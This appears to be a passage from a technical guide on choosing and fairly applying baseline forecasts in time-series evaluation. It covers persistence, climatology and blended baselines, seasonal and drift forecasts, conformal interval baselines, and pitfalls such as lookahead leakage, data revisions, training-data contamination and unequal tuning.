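A blend starts at the mean and moves a fraction $w$ of the way to the last value. Its expected squared error is $(1-2wr+w^2)\,v$. This is lowest at $w=r$, where the forecast and its error are

$$\hat y_{T+h|T}=r\,y_T+(1-r)\,\mu, \qquad E(y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h|T})^2=(1-r^2)\,v$$

The table gives the three errors in units of $v$.

| $r$ | Last value | Mean | Best blend |
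|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The last-value forecast beats the mean only when $r$, the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon, exceeds 0.5. In *Making reference solar forecasts*, Yang also names this autocorrelation as the main guide for choosing between the two. At $r=0$ the last value has twice the squared error of the mean, so its RMSE is $\sqrt2$ times as large. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) describes the same $\sqrt2$ limit for weather forecasts at long lead times, and requires a useful forecast to beat both the last value and the mean.

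The autocorrelation usually falls as the horizon grows, so the strongest baseline can change partway through a forecast. If each value keeps 90 percent of the previous deviation from the mean ($\varphi=0.9$), then $r=0.9^h$. The last value is the better baseline up to six steps ahead, and the mean is better after that. At $\varphi=0.99$, the mean becomes better at 69 steps. The average of the last few values lies between the two, but *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) points out that the long-run mean beats every short average past some horizon, so comparing a model with a short average makes little sense beyond that horizon.

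The blend is the hardest of the three to beat, and the difference is largest at middling correlations. Suppose $r=0.5$ and a model has a squared error of $0.70v$. It beats both the last value and the mean by 30 percent, but it beats the blend by only 7 percent. Murphy wrote that these results were already more than thirty years old in 1992 and had barely affected how weather forecasters verify their forecasts. He expected the skill scores of many operational forecasts to fall if the blend became the reference, which forecasting centres may find unwelcome. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, makes a similar point about replacing a random forecast with the last value, which is a harder test but can make weather models look worse.

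The blend estimates $\mu$ and $r$ from the data, so it isn't a shifted baseline. By the $k/n$ rule, estimating them adds about $2/n$ to its squared error. It therefore needs about 40 observations to beat the last value at $r=0.9$, and about 400 at $r=0.99$.

Solar forecasters have tested the blend most thoroughly. They divide the measured sunlight by what a cloudless sky would give at that hour, which removes most of the daily and yearly cycle. They forecast this ratio, called the clear-sky index, and convert the forecast back to sunlight. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) did this with hourly data from Ajaccio in Corsica. One hour ahead, the RMSE was 22.1 percent of average sunlight for the last value and 21.3 percent for the blend. Ten hours ahead, it was 49.3 percent for the last value and 34.8 percent for the blend. The blend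 therefore had about half the squared error, as expected from the formula when $r$ is near zero.

Data from the Greek island of Tilos, recorded every 15 minutes, fit the theory less well. At a horizon of 15 minutes, the RMSE was 13.5 percent for the last value and 19.3 percent for the blend. At 150 minutes, it was 116.9 percent for the last value and 26.0 percent for the blend. On a stationary series, the blend can't have a higher error than the last value if $r$ and the mean are right, so at least one of those assumptions must have failed at the short horizon. This is a good reason to test the candidates on past data instead of relying on the formula.

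The strongest baseline can also depend on the error measure. *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks* (Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland, 2022) compared baselines at four sites in south-eastern South America. On hourly data, the blend was the strongest baseline by squared error and almost matched a regression on the last five values. By absolute error, the last value was competitive up to about three hours ahead. This is probably because the clear-sky index barely changes during a run of cloudless hours, so the last value is almost exactly right, while the blend is slightly wrong because it moves towards the average. When clouds arrive, the last value has a large error, and squared error gives large errors far more weight.

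### Seasonal series

A seasonal cycle distorts the autocorrelation, which can greatly affect the choice of baseline. *WeatherBench* (2020), a public test for machine-learning weather models, scored simple forecasts of the air temperature roughly 1.5 kilometres up. Three days ahead, the RMSE was 4.23 degrees for the last value, 5.51 for a single long-run mean and 3.50 for the mean of the same calendar week in past years.

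The last value looks strong against the single mean, with a squared error 0.59 times as large. This ratio equals $2(1-r)$, so the correlation $r$ is about 0.7. Against the weekly mean, the last value's squared error is 1.46 times as large, which gives an $r$ of only about 0.27. Most of the correlation in the raw series came from the season, which makes any two July days alike. Blending the last value with the weekly mean at $r=0.27$ should give an RMSE of about 3.4 degrees, slightly better than any of the three baselines. This estimate is rough because it uses one correlation for the whole globe.

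To blend on seasonal data, the forecaster carries forward only the deviation from the seasonal average. If $c_t$ is the average for that time of the cycle, the forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+h|T}=c_{T+h}+r\,(y_T-c_T)$$

where $r$ is now the autocorrelation of the deviations. Weather forecasters call this damped persistence and still use it to judge new models. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) fitted it to past weather as a baseline for AI forecasts of weekly averages four weeks ahead. A baseline of the same family for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, comes from Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*. It combines the last value, the recent month-to-month trend and the long-run mean, and it deliberately leaves out any physics.

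The last-value forecast is a particularly poor baseline for data with a strong cycle. Suppose hourly values follow a smooth daily wave with no noise. Twelve hours ahead, $r=-1$ and the last value has a squared error of $4v$, because it forecasts the afternoon peak for the middle of the night. Its squared error averaged over a day of horizons is $2v$, so a model that halves it only matches a flat line at the mean. The seasonal-naive forecast has no error on this series.

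On real data, the average of the same hour over past days is an alternative to the seasonal-naive forecast. As with the last-value rule, copying yesterday's value beats this average only if deviations from the average correlate above 0.5 from one day to the next. Otherwise, the copy mostly adds yesterday's noise to the forecast.

When a series has more than one seasonal cycle, copying the value from one cycle earlier gives a candidate baseline for each. Electricity use, for example, has a daily and a weekly cycle. A forecast that copies the value from 24 hours earlier uses Friday's demand for Saturday and Sunday's for Monday. Copying from 168 hours earlier avoids this mismatch but reacts more slowly to a change in the weather.

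A seasonal baseline is also too weak for a series without a season. On exchange rates, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM-3 with a copy of the values from seven steps back, although exchange rates have no clear weekly cycle. On a random walk, such a copy is seven steps away from its target in the first week and fourteen in the second. Over their 14-step horizon, its average squared error is $10.5\sigma^2$, against $7.5\sigma^2$ for the last value, and its absolute error is about 22 percent higher. The copy tied with TimesFM-3 despite this handicap, though luck could have helped it because the comparison used a single forecast origin.

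### Trending series

A flat line is the wrong baseline for a series that keeps growing. Let the series change by $g$ per step on average, plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The last-value forecast falls $g$ further behind with every step, while drift estimates $g$ from the $T-1$ past changes and pays for the error in that estimate:

$$\text{last value: } h\sigma^2+h^2g^2, \qquad \text{drift: } h\sigma^2+\frac{h^2\sigma^2}{T-1}$$

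At any horizon, drift is better when the size of the true average change, $|g|$, exceeds the standard error of its estimate, $\sigma/\sqrt{T-1}$.

For a series of 100 monthly observations whose monthly changes are independent, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the expected squared error a year ahead is 84 for the last-value forecast and about 54 for the drift forecast. A model with a squared error of 60 has 29 percent less error than the last value but about 12 percent more than drift. Someone who tested the model only against the last value would report a clear improvement, even though the drift forecast, which is just a straight line, is more accurate.

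The condition often fails in finance. If a share rises by 0.03 percent a day on average and its daily changes have a standard deviation of 1 percent, adding drift lowers the expected error only when the drift is estimated from more than 1,100 daily changes, or over four years of trading. The average change in exchange rates is even closer to zero, which fits Rossi's finding that the last value without drift is the hardest baseline to beat.

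If a series grows by a steady percentage, drift works better on its logarithm, because a straight line through the original values gives forecasts that are too low. For a series with both growth and a cycle, the forecaster can copy last season's value and add the average change over one season. Without that addition, the seasonal-naive forecast of a monthly series that grows by 0.5 a month is 6 too low on average throughout the first year. If growth stops, as it did in Ebrahim and colleagues' simulated growth series, the last value becomes hard to beat. A plot usually shows which of these applies.

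### Choosing on past data

The autocorrelation alone can be misleading when a series has no fixed mean. For a random walk with $n$ observations, the average squared distance from the full-sample mean is about $n\sigma^2/6$. The last value's squared error $h$ steps ahead is $h\sigma^2$, so the mean appears more accurate whenever $h$ exceeds $n/6$. With 100 observations, it appears more accurate from 17 steps ahead, although the last value is the best forecast of a random walk at every horizon.

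The sample mean does best in this comparison only because it includes values from after each forecast. A real forecast made at origin $T$ can use only the mean of the first $T$ values, which has an expected squared error of about $h\sigma^2+T\sigma^2/3$. Rolling-origin evaluation fixes this by recomputing the mean at each origin from the values available then.

The trial run should match the final test in its horizon, its error measure and the interval between origins. For an hourly series, the forecaster might take the last eight weeks before the test period, forecast 24 hours ahead from each midnight, and compute the average error of every candidate at each horizon. This gives each candidate 56 errors per horizon, which is enough to distinguish the last value from the seasonal-naive forecast on electricity data, but not two candidates whose errors are within a few percent of each other.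 Choosing a baseline after seeing the test results gives it an unfair advantage.

With hundreds of similar series, choosing one baseline for the whole group is more reliable than choosing one for each series, because the choice is based on the errors of all of them. If the series differ a lot, for example if only some are seasonal, it makes sense to group them first.

Averaging the candidates is a good alternative to choosing one. Voyant and colleagues averaged four simple forecasts (the last value, the blend, exponential smoothing and a two-lag version of the blend) at five sites. Over horizons of one to ten hours, the average had the lowest scaled absolute error at three sites. At the other two, it was within 3 percent of the best single method, which differed between the two. The last value was 10 to 34 percent worse than the average at every site.

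### Baselines that forecast a range

Many models forecast a range of outcomes, so their baseline must too. In *Report the Floor* (2026), Valery Manokhin tests about the simplest such baseline, the last value with a margin on either side. To set the margin, he sorts the sizes of all $n$ past changes, $|y_t-y_{t-1}|$, from smallest to largest. For a 95 percent interval, the margin is the size at position $0.95(n+1)$, with the position rounded up to a whole number. With 800 past observations there are 799 changes, so the margin is the 760th smallest. With fewer than 19 changes, the position is past the end of the list and the interval is infinitely wide.

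This construction, called split conformal prediction, guarantees the stated coverage (the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval) if the order of the data doesn't matter. Order matters in a time series, so Manokhin claims no guarantee and measures the coverage instead.

His main test used 2,217 series from nine public sources, recorded at frequencies from every minute to once a day. Each method started with 800 observations and forecast the next 300 one step at a time, receiving the actual value after each forecast. The score was the width of the forecast interval plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, so lower scores are better. The table compares the last-value interval with four of its 19 rivals.

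| Rival | Share of series on which the last-value interval scored better | Its median score relative to the rival's | Rival's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Seasonal Pools (CSP) | 71% | 26% lower | 0.85 |
| Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) | 44% | 9% higher | 0.86 |
| Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) | 33% | 10% higher | 0.90 |
| Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI) | 24% | 29% higher | 0.89 |

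The 71 percent is less impressive than it looks because Manokhin designed CSP for seasonal forecasts many steps ahead, and he says a one-step test doesn't suit it. The result does show that a published method can lose to a last-value interval when used at the wrong horizon. Methods that adjust their intervals as the data drift, such as ACI and SPCI, beat the last-value interval on most series. Of the 19 rivals, ten did so, six lost to it and three were about level.

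The last-value interval contained 91 percent of outcomes instead of the intended 95. It missed almost twice as often as it should have, but no competing method covered more. Manokhin ran the competing methods at their default settings, so tuned versions might do better.

The last-value interval did much worse many steps ahead. On six datasets, with horizons of 24 hours or 30 days, it had the worst average rank of eight methods and covered 76 percent of outcomes. On the four hourly datasets, its coverage fell from 99 percent one step ahead to 64 percent partway through the day. CSP ranked first. DeepNPTS, the only trained neural network, ranked fourth, but its 95 percent intervals covered 66 percent of outcomes.

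The collapse has two causes: a flat forecast misses the daily cycle, and Manokhin used the margin from one-step changes at every horizon. On a random walk, the change over 24 steps has $\sqrt{24}\approx4.9$ times the spread of a one-step change, so a 95 percent margin for one step covers only about 31 percent of outcomes 24 steps ahead. The remedy is to take the margin for horizon $h$ from past changes over $h$ steps. According to the guide *Introducing the flatline forecaster*, software from Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group does this by building its intervals from the flat forecast's past errors.

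Manokhin's remedy switches between two baselines. For each horizon $h$, the forecaster computes the median size of past changes over $h$ steps and over one season. If the first is no larger, the forecaster uses the last-value interval, and otherwise the seasonal-naive interval. For horizons within one season, this is close to choosing whichever lag, $h$ or the season length, has the higher autocorrelation. On the hourly data, the method switched to the seasonal-naive interval after two or three steps, and coverage stayed between 0.85 and 0.99 at every horizon. Over the six datasets, it ranked slightly ahead of the seasonal-naive interval but well behind CSP.

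When the horizon is exactly one season, both forecasts copy the same value, so the medians tie. The rule then selects the last-value interval with its one-step margin. Giving ties to the seasonal-naive interval would be safer.

### How far the choice can change a verdict

Epidemic forecasting shows how much the choice of baseline matters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts to a shared US collection, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* describes the hub's baseline, which used the latest week's deaths as its median and set its range from past weekly changes. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus, uses the same kind of baseline. It counts each past change once as a rise and once as a fall, which centres the range on the last value, and cuts the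 range off at zero to rule out negative case counts. This baseline never forecasts growth, so any model that extends a rising wave can beat it until the peak.

*Mind the Baseline*, published in 2025, tested ten baselines on data from the COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For influenza, the share of models that outperformed the baseline ranged from 10 to 93 percent, depending on which baseline was used. The same forecasts could therefore support the claim that almost every model is useful or that almost none is. No baseline met all of the study's criteria for a good one. Baselines with accurate coverage didn't necessarily forecast well, partly because a very wide forecast range can have good coverage and still be of little use. In Manokhin's test, a method that samples from the whole history covered 95 percent of outcomes but ranked seventh of eight.

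The ten baselines probably resemble those in Stapper and Funk's forecasting software, *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl*, since Manuel Stapper also published the study's code. The software's ten include the last value, the average of recent values, values from similar dates in past years, a fitted trend line, and small fitted models such as ARMA and exponential smoothing. Part of the range from 10 to 93 percent may therefore come from how much modelling a "baseline" is allowed to contain.

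The choice also changed the ranking of the models. This can happen when the baseline's error varies from week to week and the evaluator averages the weekly ratios, because each week's errors are divided by a different number. Suppose model A has errors of 10 and 2 in two weeks, and model B has errors of 6 and 5. If the baseline's errors are 10 and 10, the average ratios are 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B, so B wins. If they are 20 and 4, the averages are 0.50 and 0.78, so A wins. A geometric mean, which *fev-bench* uses, gives the same order with either baseline as long as all models forecast the same weeks.

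Several groups now recommend running more than one baseline. Keyel and Kilpatrick (2023) studied West Nile virus forecasts in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models* and argue for a combination of baselines, with the overall mean as the minimum standard. TS-Arena, a public leaderboard for pretrained forecasters, lists four on its page *Statistical Baselines*: the last value, the seasonal-naive forecast, a moving average and a seasonal average. These four guard against most of the mistakes above, but not a missing trend, which a drift forecast would cover.

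The seasonal-naive forecast beat every pretrained network on four of Tan Jerome and Simon's datasets, so the same page goes too far when it says that a pretrained network that loses to this forecast is almost certainly misconfigured or has a data problem. On one of those datasets, exchange rates, a better configuration is unlikely to help much because the series are so close to random walks.

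## Giving the baseline and the model the same data, timing and effort

A baseline that suits the series can still give a misleading error ratio. It may copy a value that was not yet available at the forecast origin, or the model may receive newer data or far more tuning than the methods it is compared with. Most of these faults show up in the results. Timing is worth checking first, because timing mistakes are easy to make and can outweigh all the others.

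### Timing

In most data software, one line of code can create a shifted baseline by moving a column down some number of rows. A one-step forecast needs a shift of one row. With daily data, a forecast seven days ahead needs a shift of seven rows, because someone forecasting next Monday's sales this Monday has no sales figures later than this Monday's. A shift of one row would copy next Sunday's sales, which nobody knows yet.

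On a random walk, the typical change over $h$ steps is $\sqrt h$ times the typical change over one. If a 7-step model is compared with a one-row shift, the baseline's absolute error is therefore too small by a factor of $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65. A model that cuts the error of the correct seven-row shift by 20 percent would have $0.8\times2.65\approx2.1$ times the error of the one-row shift, and a forecaster who trusted the comparison would reject a useful model.

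The reverse mistake favours the model. The analyst forecasts the baseline as a flat line from one origin at the start of the test period, but gives the model each actual value as it arrives. After $h$ steps of a random walk, the flat line's expected squared error is $h\sigma^2$, which averages $48.5\sigma^2$ over 96 steps. A model that only copies the newest value has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$ at every step, so it appears to cut the error by 98 percent. Both are last-value forecasts and differ only in how often they get a new value.

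| Steps, $H$ | Factor by which a one-row shift understates the absolute error $H$ steps ahead | Apparent cut in squared error from copying at every step, against a flat line over $H$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.65 | 75% |
| 24 | 4.90 | 92% |
| 96 | 9.80 | 98% |

The second mistake comes from ordinary working habits. Hewamalage and colleagues note that machine-learning practitioners usually feed a trained model new observations without retraining it, whereas software for ARIMA and exponential smoothing usually refits at every origin. To avoid refitting, an analyst may keep the classical methods and the baseline at one origin while giving the neural network new observations at later ones.

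Listing errors by horizon reveals both mistakes. On a series close to a random walk, the squared error of any forecast that uses only data up to the origin grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, so a method that is about as accurate 96 steps ahead as one step ahead is using values from after the origin. On a series that returns to a mean, the error eventually levels off, but it should still rise over the first few steps. The seasonal-naive forecast is an exception, because its error can stay level within one season.

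Many series arrive late. If the newest available value lies $d$ steps before the origin, a baseline forecasting $h$ steps ahead must use a shift of at least $h+d$. A seasonal copy needs the smallest multiple of the season length that is at least $h+d$. Suppose meter readings arrive six hours late and the task is to forecast the next 24 hours of electricity use. For the first 18 hours, the baseline can copy the value from 24 hours before the target. From the 19th hour on, that reading has not arrived by the time of the forecast, so the baseline has to go back 48 hours. Ignoring the delay makes the baseline look too accurate. For example, if monthly data arrive one month late, a one-month-ahead forecast that copies the previous month's value has half the expected squared error on a random walk that the baseline could achieve with the available data.

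Late data can favour the model too. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that forecasts one day ahead from summary statistics for the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so for staff who work nine to five it effectively gives a same-day forecast. A baseline that copies yesterday's total because today's isn't complete at five o'clock would be most of a day behind. The remedy is to record when each input became available and cut off every method's data at the same moment.

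The input data can end before the forecast is issued. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) compares forecasts of the carbon intensity (emissions per unit of power) of Nordic electricity over the next 96 hours. In its live test, each forecast starts at midnight and uses data only up to then, but a scheduled job issues it a few hours later. The comparison stays fair, although a user would get the forecast too late for the first few hours.

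### Figures that change after publication

Statistical offices revise their figures. The US government, for example, publishes several estimates of each quarter's economic output and keeps revising them for years. A file downloaded today usually holds only the latest version, so a baseline that copies from it uses numbers that nobody had at the forecast origin.

The effect can be as large as many published gains. Suppose that the final figures follow a random walk whose steps have variance $\sigma^2$, and that each first release differs from the final figure by an independent error with variance $0.25\sigma^2$. A real-time forecaster can copy only the first release, which gives an expected squared error of $1.25\sigma^2$ against the next final figure. Copying the final figure from today's file gives an error of $\sigma^2$. If the baseline does this while the model receives only first releases,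 as it should, the baseline's error is 20 percent too low. If the analyst instead fits and runs the model on today's file while the baseline copies first releases, the model has the advantage.

If two downloads of the same series, made a year apart, show different values for the same past months, the series has been revised. For US economic data, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive, ALFRED, of series as they stood on past dates. With such an archive, every method can use the version that existed at each forecast origin, in which the newest figure is a first release and older ones already include revisions. The analyst also has to decide in advance whether to score forecasts against the first release or a later one. Market prices are rarely revised, so exchange rates avoid this problem.

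### Processing that uses the whole series

Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing, decomposing or normalising a whole series before splitting it into training and test data. Smoothing shows how strong this leak can be. A centred three-point average replaces each value by

$$s_T=\frac{y_{T-1}+y_T+y_{T+1}}{3}$$

which already contains the next value. On a random walk, a forecast that copies $s_T$ misses $y_{T+1}$ by a third of the latest change plus two thirds of the coming one. Its expected squared error is $5\sigma^2/9$, or 44 percent below the last-value forecast, which no honest method can beat on such a series. A model that also receives the raw values can do even better, because $3s_T-y_T-y_{T-1}$ is exactly the next value.

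Normalising a series leaks less information about the future, but the leak can still matter. Suppose an analyst rescales a series so that its lowest value over the whole period is 0 and its highest is 1. If the highest value up to the origin is 0.5, the series must reach 1 later, and a flexible model can learn to forecast a rise. Computing the scale only from data up to the origin removes the leak. Summary features of a series, such as its average or the strength of its seasonality, can leak in the same way and have the same fix.

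To catch most leaks of this kind, the analyst can pick an origin, replace every later value with nonsense such as a million, and rerun the entire process, including the cleaning and scaling. If any forecast from that origin changes, some step has used future data. This test also catches a baseline whose shift is too short. A good second check is to run the whole process on a simulated random walk, where only a leak can make a model beat the last-value forecast in the long run.

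Outside variables need similar care. For example, a demand model may receive the actual temperature for the day it forecasts, when only a weather forecast was available at the time. Meese and Rogoff gave their exchange-rate models the true future values of the outside variables, which made the models' failure more convincing. If the models had won, the result would have shown little, because real forecasters would not have had those values.

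Even legitimate outside variables make a comparison harder to interpret. A shifted baseline can't use them, so part of a model's gain may come from the extra information, which a simple regression could also use. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, added such variables to some leading networks and removed them from others, and found large shifts in performance. Running the model with and without its extra inputs shows how much of the gain comes from the added information.

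### Test data that a network has already seen

Replacing future values with nonsense can't reveal whether a developer trained the network on the test series earlier. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasters. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6 percent had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the 22 networks. This is a serious obstacle to ranking many networks against each other. More datasets are available for comparing a baseline with a single network, because only that network must not have been trained on them.

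Dataset names don't reliably show whether training and test data overlap. The same electricity dataset appears under three names in different collections, while two collections use the same name for different ride-sharing datasets, one with Uber data and the other with Lyft data. Meyer and colleagues also found that the developers of Lag-Llama and Timer trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used as unseen test data.

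It is less certain how much overlap between training and test data helps. Meyer and colleagues summarise an experiment in which the GIFT-Eval team compared two versions of Moirai, Salesforce's pretrained forecaster. The older version was trained on data that included 0.1 percent of the test collection, and the other was trained on clean data. The older version's average percentage error was lower by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. The advantage was 34 points for the largest network and only 4 for the smallest, as one would expect if bigger networks memorise more.

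These averages are rough because the table behind them has only 36 pairs of errors and lists the same six pairs under two different datasets, probably by mistake in copying. The two versions were also trained on different collections, so the leaked part may not explain the whole gap.

In a second case, a benchmark unintentionally included three datasets on which some of its pretrained networks had trained. Meyer and colleagues report that those networks beat the best model that hadn't trained on these datasets by 47 to 184 percent, while the best pretrained network's advantage on the other datasets was 0.3 to 14 percent. They describe the larger figures as reductions in error, but an error can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the figures presumably measure how much higher the other models' errors were.

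A network can also benefit from training on series that resemble the test series and cover the same dates. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast ridership on the Madrid metro with a model trained only on other kinds of transport. The mean absolute error was 248 when the training series ran through the test period and 439 when they ended before it. The model had no metro data, but the other series showed which days were busy.

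This was an extreme case, since nearly all the training series moved with the metro. Meyer and colleagues tested a less extreme one, the stock-market crash of early 2020. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices, and kept the S&P 500 out of the training data. In one version the indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the version with the later data had an average absolute error of 190, against 217 for the other, and did better in eight of ten training runs. After that date the two were level. The runs of each version differed only in their random starting points, so the result comes from one crash in one index.

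Starting the test period after the latest training data of every network in the comparison prevents overlap between the two. Many developers don't publish the date their training data ends. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses the date a network's weight file last changed on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, because the network can't have learned from anything recorded later. It compares each network's accuracy before and after that date. Accuracy can change because a later period is harder to forecast, so the error ratio against a shifted baseline is a better measure than the error itself. A ratio that gets clearly worse after the date is a sign of overlap.

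Testing on recent data ensures that a pretrained network has not memorised the values, but the network may still be familiar with that type of series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found the largest gain for pretrained networks, 28 percent over the best classical method, on weekly Wikipedia page views, which also make up most of the data on which Google trained TimesFM. To check whether this mattered, they ranked six pretrained networks on the same series, so that the difficulty of the series could not explain the result. The TimesFM networks ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos networks on Wikipedia and only 0.09 places ahead elsewhere. The effect is small, and they acknowledge that TimesFM might be better on Wikipedia for other reasons. Such familiarity is a real advantage for someone who forecasts page views, but it makes a win on Wikipedia weak evidence for someone who forecasts hospital admissions.

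A recent test period also doesn't stop researchers from trying several settings after they have seen the outcomes. The carbon-intensity study makes this point about its own hold-out data, which came from after the networks' release but before the researchers ran their forecasts. Live evaluation prevents such retries. *TS-Arena*, for example, accepts only forecasts submitted before the outcomes exist. However, a network can still benefit from its familiarity with the type of series, and slow series require a long wait. Even without live evaluation, Moghadasi and Ghaderi had only eight complete months of data after their origin, so they cut their monthly horizon from the usual 18 steps to 8.

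Pretrained networks keep some of their lead on unfamiliar data. Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026), in *TempusBench*, report that all but one of the pretrained networks on GIFT-Eval had test data in their training collections. They assembled 73 new datasets that no openly released network had trained on. On single-series tasks, the best network, TiRex, had an average win rate of 75 percent by absolute error, compared with 43 percent for ARIMA and 29 percent for the seasonal-naive forecast. Overlap therefore can't fully explain the networks' good results, although the new datasets could still share dates with related training series.

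General language models are harder to test, because they may have memorised published figures by name and date. *Recall Residualisation* tested five leading language models on four benchmarks. Their signals correlated with the outcomes at up to 0.93, but at most 0.17 after the researchers removed the part that each model's direct recall of the values could explain. Pretrained forecasters that received only the numbers did about as well on the same months as a one-parameter autoregression. If a language model's forecasts get much worse when the analyst hides the name and dates of a series, the model was probably recalling the values.

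### Equal tuning

A shifted baseline has only its lag to tune, so unequal tuning effort harms it less than the model's other rivals, including the small fitted models that a sensible forecaster would consider. Unequal effort can favour either side. A sceptic who compares a shifted baseline with a badly configured network makes the same mistake as a developer who compares a carefully tuned network with poorly tuned classical methods.

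*LLMs and Foundational Models* (Bergmeir, 2024) identifies problems in research on pretrained forecasters, and in August 2026 Hyndman called badly implemented statistical baselines the biggest of them. Studies routinely compare a new network with under-tuned classical methods, or with single methods instead of the averages of several that had done well in competitions. According to Hyndman, Bergmeir also found studies that used no statistical benchmark or chose their benchmarks very selectively. Hyndman advises asking how the researchers tuned the benchmarks, and whether the benchmarks had the same advantages as in the studies that first showed they were strong.

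Comparing a model with individual baselines instead of their average can exaggerate its advantage. If $N$ forecasts have errors of the same size that correlate at $c$, the squared error of their average is $c+(1-c)/N$ times that of a single forecast. For four methods with $c=0.8$, this is 0.85, so a network that only matches the average of four classical methods would appear to beat each of them by 15 percent in squared error. A developer who compares the average of ten training runs of a network with one run of a rival gets the same kind of unfair advantage.

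The training objective matters as well. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that score by absolute error and train only the proposed model to minimise it, while every rival minimises squared error. Suppose outcomes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a simple model of skewed demand. A model trained on absolute error forecasts the median, 0.69, and has a mean absolute error of 0.69. A model trained on squared error forecasts the mean and has a mean absolute error of 0.74. The first model appears 6 percent better, although both use the same information. By squared error, the second is about 9 percent better. A ranking that reverses when the measure changes suggests that the methods had different objectives.

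Giving every method the same settings isn't always fair. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that most methods compare performance with an input of 96 past values. For hourly data, that covers four days, which is too short to show a network the weekly cycle. A baseline that copies the value from 168 hours earlier uses a number outside the network's input, so its win would be weak evidence about the network. It is fairer to give every method access to the same history and let each use as much of it as helps on earlier data.

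Goktas and colleagues automate that rule. For every model with settings to choose, their software tries the possible combinations on rolling windows of earlier data, keeps the one with the lowest absolute error and only then computes the test error. This procedure is sound, but it can't guarantee that every method works properly. Theta's win rate on single series was 22 percent, below the seasonal-naive forecast's, although Theta won the M3 competition and beat the seasonal-naive forecast on the M4 series that Ebrahim and colleagues rescored. Theta may not suit the data, but when a good classical method loses to a shifted baseline, its configuration should be checked.

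### When small changes of setup change the winner

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained about 5,000 networks to tune eight models on 14 datasets. They found that slight changes to the experimental setup or the error measure could overturn claims of progress. An earlier version, *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), gives detailed results for five models. For each model, the researchers ran 40 trials per search to choose settings, including input length, then trained the best version three times.

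Tuning alone reduced error by as much as most reported advances. In forecasts of weather data 96 steps ahead, the squared error of DLinear, a simple linear model, fell 15 percent, from 0.198 with shared settings to 0.168 with settings tuned for it. The shared settings limited its input to 96 values, although its developers had warned that it needs at least 336.

The choice of datasets mattered even more. Averaged over all 14, iTransformer had a squared error of 0.57, compared with 0.71 for TimeXer, 0.74 for PatchTST and 0.80 for DLinear. Without one dataset of brain recordings, all four had errors between 0.48 and 0.51. Roque and others, cited by Meyer and colleagues, found that 46 percent of the methods they tested could each be made to look best by choosing four suitable datasets.

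Leaving out one of the four usual horizons also changed which method performed best. The table shows the average squared error on six datasets, and the last column shows the lowest in each row.

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 | TimeXer |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 | TimeXer |
| 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 | DLinear |
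| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 | iTransformer |

The differences between the three transformers are tiny, so changes in their order mean little. DLinear's jump from last place to first probably has a different cause, which is that at least one training run at 336 steps went wrong. Its error, calculated from the four averages, was about 0.68 at 336 steps and 0.47 at 720, whereas errors normally rise with the horizon.

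The five-model study has no shifted baseline, which matters for its results on daily exchange rates. The best run of every tuned model had an average squared error above 0.66 over the four horizons. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the last-value forecast had an error of 0.081 at 96 steps and 0.823 at 720. Even if its error at the two middle horizons had been as high as at 720 steps, its average would have been 0.64. So if both studies scaled and split the data in the same way, none of the five models matched the last-value forecast, even after 40 trials of tuning.

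### Choosing the best of many shifts

An analyst can also give a baseline too much effort. Suppose an hourly series is only independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ around a constant level. Copying the value from any earlier hour then has the same expected squared error, $2\sigma^2$. If the analyst tries every shift from 1 to 24 hours on a test of 50 one-step forecasts and reports the best, the reported error will on average be about a quarter too low. A model with the same expected error as the copy will then look about a third worse. With 1,000 forecasts, the reported error is still about 6 percent too low. A developer who picks the best of 24 versions of a network on the test data gains the same kind of advantage.

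If the winning shift has no explanation, such as 17 hours on electricity data, or changes from one test window to the next, it may have won by chance. This is much less likely when the candidates are limited to the natural lags (one step, one day and one week for hourly data), and the analyst can choose among them on earlier data.

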